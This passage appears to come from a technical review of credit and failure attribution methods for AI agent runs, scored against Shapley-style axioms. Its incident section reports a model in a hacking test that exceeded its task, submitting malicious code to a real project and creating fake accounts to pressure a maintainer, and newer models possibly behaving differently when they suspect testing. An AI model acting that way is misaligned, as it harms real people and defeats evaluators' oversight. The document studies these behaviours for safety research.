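| Refusal | 409 | 15% | 70% | 50% |
| All | 1,349 | 37% | 54% | 38% |

Overall, the incremental method did no better than the rule that ignores the content of the run. Its good result on ordinary tasks includes 117 runs in which only a system message and the user's instruction came before the action. The incremental method and leave-one-out both identified the cause in all of those. In the other 292 ordinary tasks, the incremental method found 47 per cent of the causes and leave-one-out found 12 per cent.

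Leave-one-out probably did so badly there because of redundancy. The cause of an ordinary action is typically the user's original request, and later steps tend to repeat what the user wants, so deleting the request changes little. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out found 85 per cent of the causes that came immediately before the action but only 37 per cent of more distant ones.

The incremental method may have the opposite bias. An early message that introduces the topic can greatly raise the probability of the final text, leaving a smaller gain for the decisive component. The results for intermediate steps are broadly consistent with this. In all three collections, leave-one-out recovered more of the late steps that carried out an unsafe action. The incremental method recovered more of the early steps of an attack in two collections, but none in the third.

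### What a single label can test

Both measures of success in the benchmark depend only on how a method ranks the components. Adding the same constant to every share leaves the ranking unchanged but changes the total, so a method could be made to satisfy or violate completeness without affecting its result. But a developer can check completeness without labels by adding up the shares and comparing the total with the difference between the two scores.

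Scoring against a single label can even penalize methods that satisfy symmetry. Suppose either of two messages alone would have triggered an unsafe action, and the annotator labels the first. A method that gives them equal credit and breaks the tie at random matches the label half the time, while one that always credits the earlier message matches it every time, despite violating symmetry.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* defends the single label by arguing that a list of equal causes would be harder to annotate consistently and would not separate the root cause from steps that passed on its influence. That is reasonable for a debugging tool. To test symmetry, developers could put the same instruction in two tool results, rerun the agent to confirm that each has the same effect, and check whether the method gives them equal shares.

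### Finding the step that went wrong

Failure attribution tries to find the agent or step responsible for a failed run. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced a benchmark for it, Who&When, in 2025. Many of the methods ask a language model to read the log and identify the responsible agent or step. Qian and colleagues report that general-purpose models struggled to find the exact step on Who&When.

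The implied score is the run's failure and the players are its agents or steps, but the judge names one player instead of assigning each a share of the failure. The baseline is often unstated, because a judge can call a step wrong without specifying what the agent should have done. If either of two errors alone was enough to ruin the run, the judge still has to choose one, even though correcting only that one would not have saved the run.

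A run may also contain attempts to repair an earlier error. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, criticise an existing training method that finds the first error in a chain of reasoning and marks everything after it as invalid. In a team of agents, that method would penalise an agent for trying to fix another agent's mistake. They propose that a judge should instead check whether each later message moves the run back towards success, so that a repair gets credit even if the run fails. They argue for this way of assigning credit but report no experiments.

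The search procedure can miss the repairs it is meant to credit. It looks for the first error by binary search, asking a judge whether the run is still on track at the halfway point, then searching the second half if it is and the first half if it isn't. Suppose a run of ten messages has an error at message 3, a repair at message 5 and a fatal error at message 8. The judge finds the run on track after five messages, so the search moves to the second half and returns message 8. The procedure looks for repairs only after the error it has found, so the repair at message 5 gets no credit.

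The telescoping identity gives credit for repairs without a special rule. Suppose in this run the chance of success starts at 0.8, falls to 0.2 at the first error, rises to 0.6 with the repair and falls to 0 at the second error. The shares are −0.6, +0.4 and −0.6, which add up to the total change of −0.8. Estimating those chances is difficult because it takes many rollouts at each step.

Yang and colleagues use the Shapley value for successful runs. The score is the team's result, between 0 and 1, and an absent agent follows a fixed baseline policy, such as doing nothing. They do not use the Shapley value for failed runs because the shares would have to sum to zero, which they think blurs responsibility. But shares that sum to zero can still show which agent is responsible. If a planner and a worker would succeed together but a third agent always ruins the result, the shares are 1/6, 1/6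 and −1/3. Yang and colleagues also equate the sum of the shares with the team's full score, which is correct only if a team made up entirely of baseline policies scores zero.

Each agent's share $\phi$ is then split among its $k$ messages. A judge labels message $t$ with $s_t=1$ if it advances the agent's contribution, −1 if it works against it and 0 if it is neutral. The message gets

$$\phi\left[\frac1k+\lambda(s_t-\bar s)\right],$$

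where $\bar s$ is the agent's average label and $\lambda$ determines how much the labels matter. With $\phi=0.6$, $\lambda=0.5$ and one message of each kind, the shares are 0.5, −0.1 and 0.2. They always add up to $\phi$, whatever the judge decides. But a neutral message gets 0.2 even if it had no effect, which violates the dummy axiom.

### Credit for training a team

*Who Deserves the Reward?* presents SHARP, a method for training a planner that divides a question into subtasks and workers that carry them out. The score $R$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The baseline for each worker $m$ is the same run $\tau$ with that worker's part masked and the rest preserved. The worker's credit is

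$$c_m=R(\tau)-R(\tau^{\setminus m}).$$

The planner gets a scaled average of the workers' positive credits. Computing a worker's credit takes only one comparison.

If two workers independently find the answer, removing either one doesn't change the outcome. Both workers and the planner get 0, although the run succeeded. If the answer needs both workers, each gets 1, for a total of 2. The Shapley value, with the two workers as the players, would give each 1/2 in both cases.

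The workers' credits satisfy sensitivity, dummy and symmetry. The planner's credit follows a different rule, which may discourage waste but does not measure the planner's own effect. For example, if the planner adds an idle worker to a run with one essential worker, the planner's credit falls by half.

Completeness matters little for this use, because nobody presents the credits as shares of an outcome. SHARP combines them with rewards for correct answers and valid tool calls, then measures each agent's reward relative to its rewards in other attempts at the same question. These steps would remove any exact sum. Performance monotonicity is more useful, and credit from a single removal satisfies it as long as the comparison run doesn't depend on what the worker did.

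With the model Qwen3-8B, SHARP averaged 32.6 on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.8 for the best trained team without individual credit. On one of them, MuSiQue, the score was 47.0 with no individual credit, 47.6 with credit for the planner only, 48.0 with credit for the workers only and 50.8 with both. About 2.2 points of the 3.8-point gain therefore come from the interaction between the two kinds of credit. These results show that the credits help training, but not that they are accurate.

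After training, 13 per cent of workers had positive credit and 4.4 per cent had negative credit. *Who Deserves the Reward?* suggests that many of the others could be redundant or neutral. An operator who wants to cut costs could remove two neutral workers without losing the answer, but removing two redundant ones together could lose it.

### Attributions and execution traces

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared feature attribution with diagnosis from an agent's execution trace, the log of its actions and their results. They first applied standard attribution methods to models that classify job advertisements. Under small changes, the word rankings were fairly stable for a simpler model (rank correlation 0.86) and less stable for a neural network (0.61).

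They then studied agents on 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web tasks. A language model that was not shown the outcomes read each trace and marked which of six rules the agent had broken. In the airline tasks, the agent lost track of the task's state in 53 per cent of failed runs and 19 per cent of successful ones. Runs with this fault succeeded 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 73.5 per cent for runs without it.

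The evidence is weaker than it appears from these figures. The difference between 53 and 19 per cent is about two and a half standard errors and is the largest of the six differences in the airline tasks. The percentages also fit 19 failures and 31 successes, but the paper reports 22 and 28 elsewhere. Only two of the web tasks succeeded, too few for a useful comparison.

To compare this with attribution, Chaduvula and colleagues trained a small regression model to predict success from the six marks and applied SHAP to it. SHAP ranked the faults by their overall influence on the prediction but did not show where a particular run had gone wrong. The researchers conclude that attribution methods cannot reliably diagnose agents' failures. But the players were the six marks and the score was the regression model's prediction. The agent's instructions, actions and tool results were not players.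 SHAP had no information about individual steps, so the experiment does not test whether an attribution to steps could find the fault.

Trace diagnosis may flag a broken rule that made no difference to the outcome. The agent had used tools incorrectly in 45 per cent of successful airline runs and only 32 per cent of failed ones. An investigator can use a trace to identify and locate a fault, but has to correct it and rerun the agent from that point to find out whether it mattered.

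### A real investigation

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

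The model had often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. This suggests the contrastive question of whether it would have attacked less if the prompt had said that the target was real. AISI rebuilt the scenario as a simulation and reran it with changed information. In attribution terms, the player is the statement about the target, the baseline is the scenario without that statement, and the score is the rate of attacks. Because the model generated new runs, this was resampling rather than an exact replay of the July run.

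Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They judged that its reasons for thinking the people were simulated were invalid, and found similar results in models from other companies.

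The experiment makes it unlikely that the attacks happened mainly because nobody had told the model that the target was real. It also casts doubt on the model's own explanation, that it believed the people were simulated. If that belief had been driving the attacks, telling the model that the people were real should have reduced them, provided the model believed it. Whether it did is hard to verify. The target in the rebuilt scenario really was simulated, so a model that doubted the statement would have been right.

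The attacks could also have been overdetermined. For instance, a strong drive to finish the task might have been enough to cause them without the information, which might still matter in other circumstances. The experiment measures the average rate of attacks in the rebuilt scenario, so it cannot establish what caused the July run.

Comparing models is even harder. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs more often described the situation as a test. The lower attack rate could reflect better behaviour, a response to suspected testing, or both.

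Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The contrast supports this advice and did not require dividing responsibility among all parts of the run. AISI asked specifically about one piece of information, so completeness and symmetry did not affect the answer.

### The methods against the axioms

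In the table, "proved" means the property follows from the method's formula when the scores are exact, and "fails" means a counterexample exists. The last column lists what researchers have measured.

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity | Dummy | Symmetry | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental gains | Proved | Proved | Proved | Fails | Ranked 37% of labelled causes first |
| Combined sentence scores | Fails | Fails | Fails | Proved | Agreed with readers in 94% of cases from eight runs |
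| Leave-one-out | Fails | Proved | Proved | Proved | Ranked 54% of labelled causes first |
| SHARP, workers only | Fails | Proved | Proved | Proved | Improved training; accuracy of credit unknown |
| Shapley shares for agents in successful runs | Proved | Proved | Proved | Proved | Unknown |
| Those shares split among messages | Proved | Fails | Fails | Unknown | Unknown |
| Judge names the faulty step | No shares | Unknown | Unknown | Fails | Judges struggled to find the exact step |
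| Trace diagnosis by broken rules | No shares | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | One fault 2.7 times as common in failed airline runs |
| SHAP on the broken-rule marks | Regression model only | Regression model only | Regression model only | Regression model only | Ranked faults overall; effects on the agent unknown |
| AISI's contrast | No shares to sum | One effect tested | One effect tested | Only one player | Statement did not lower the attack rate |
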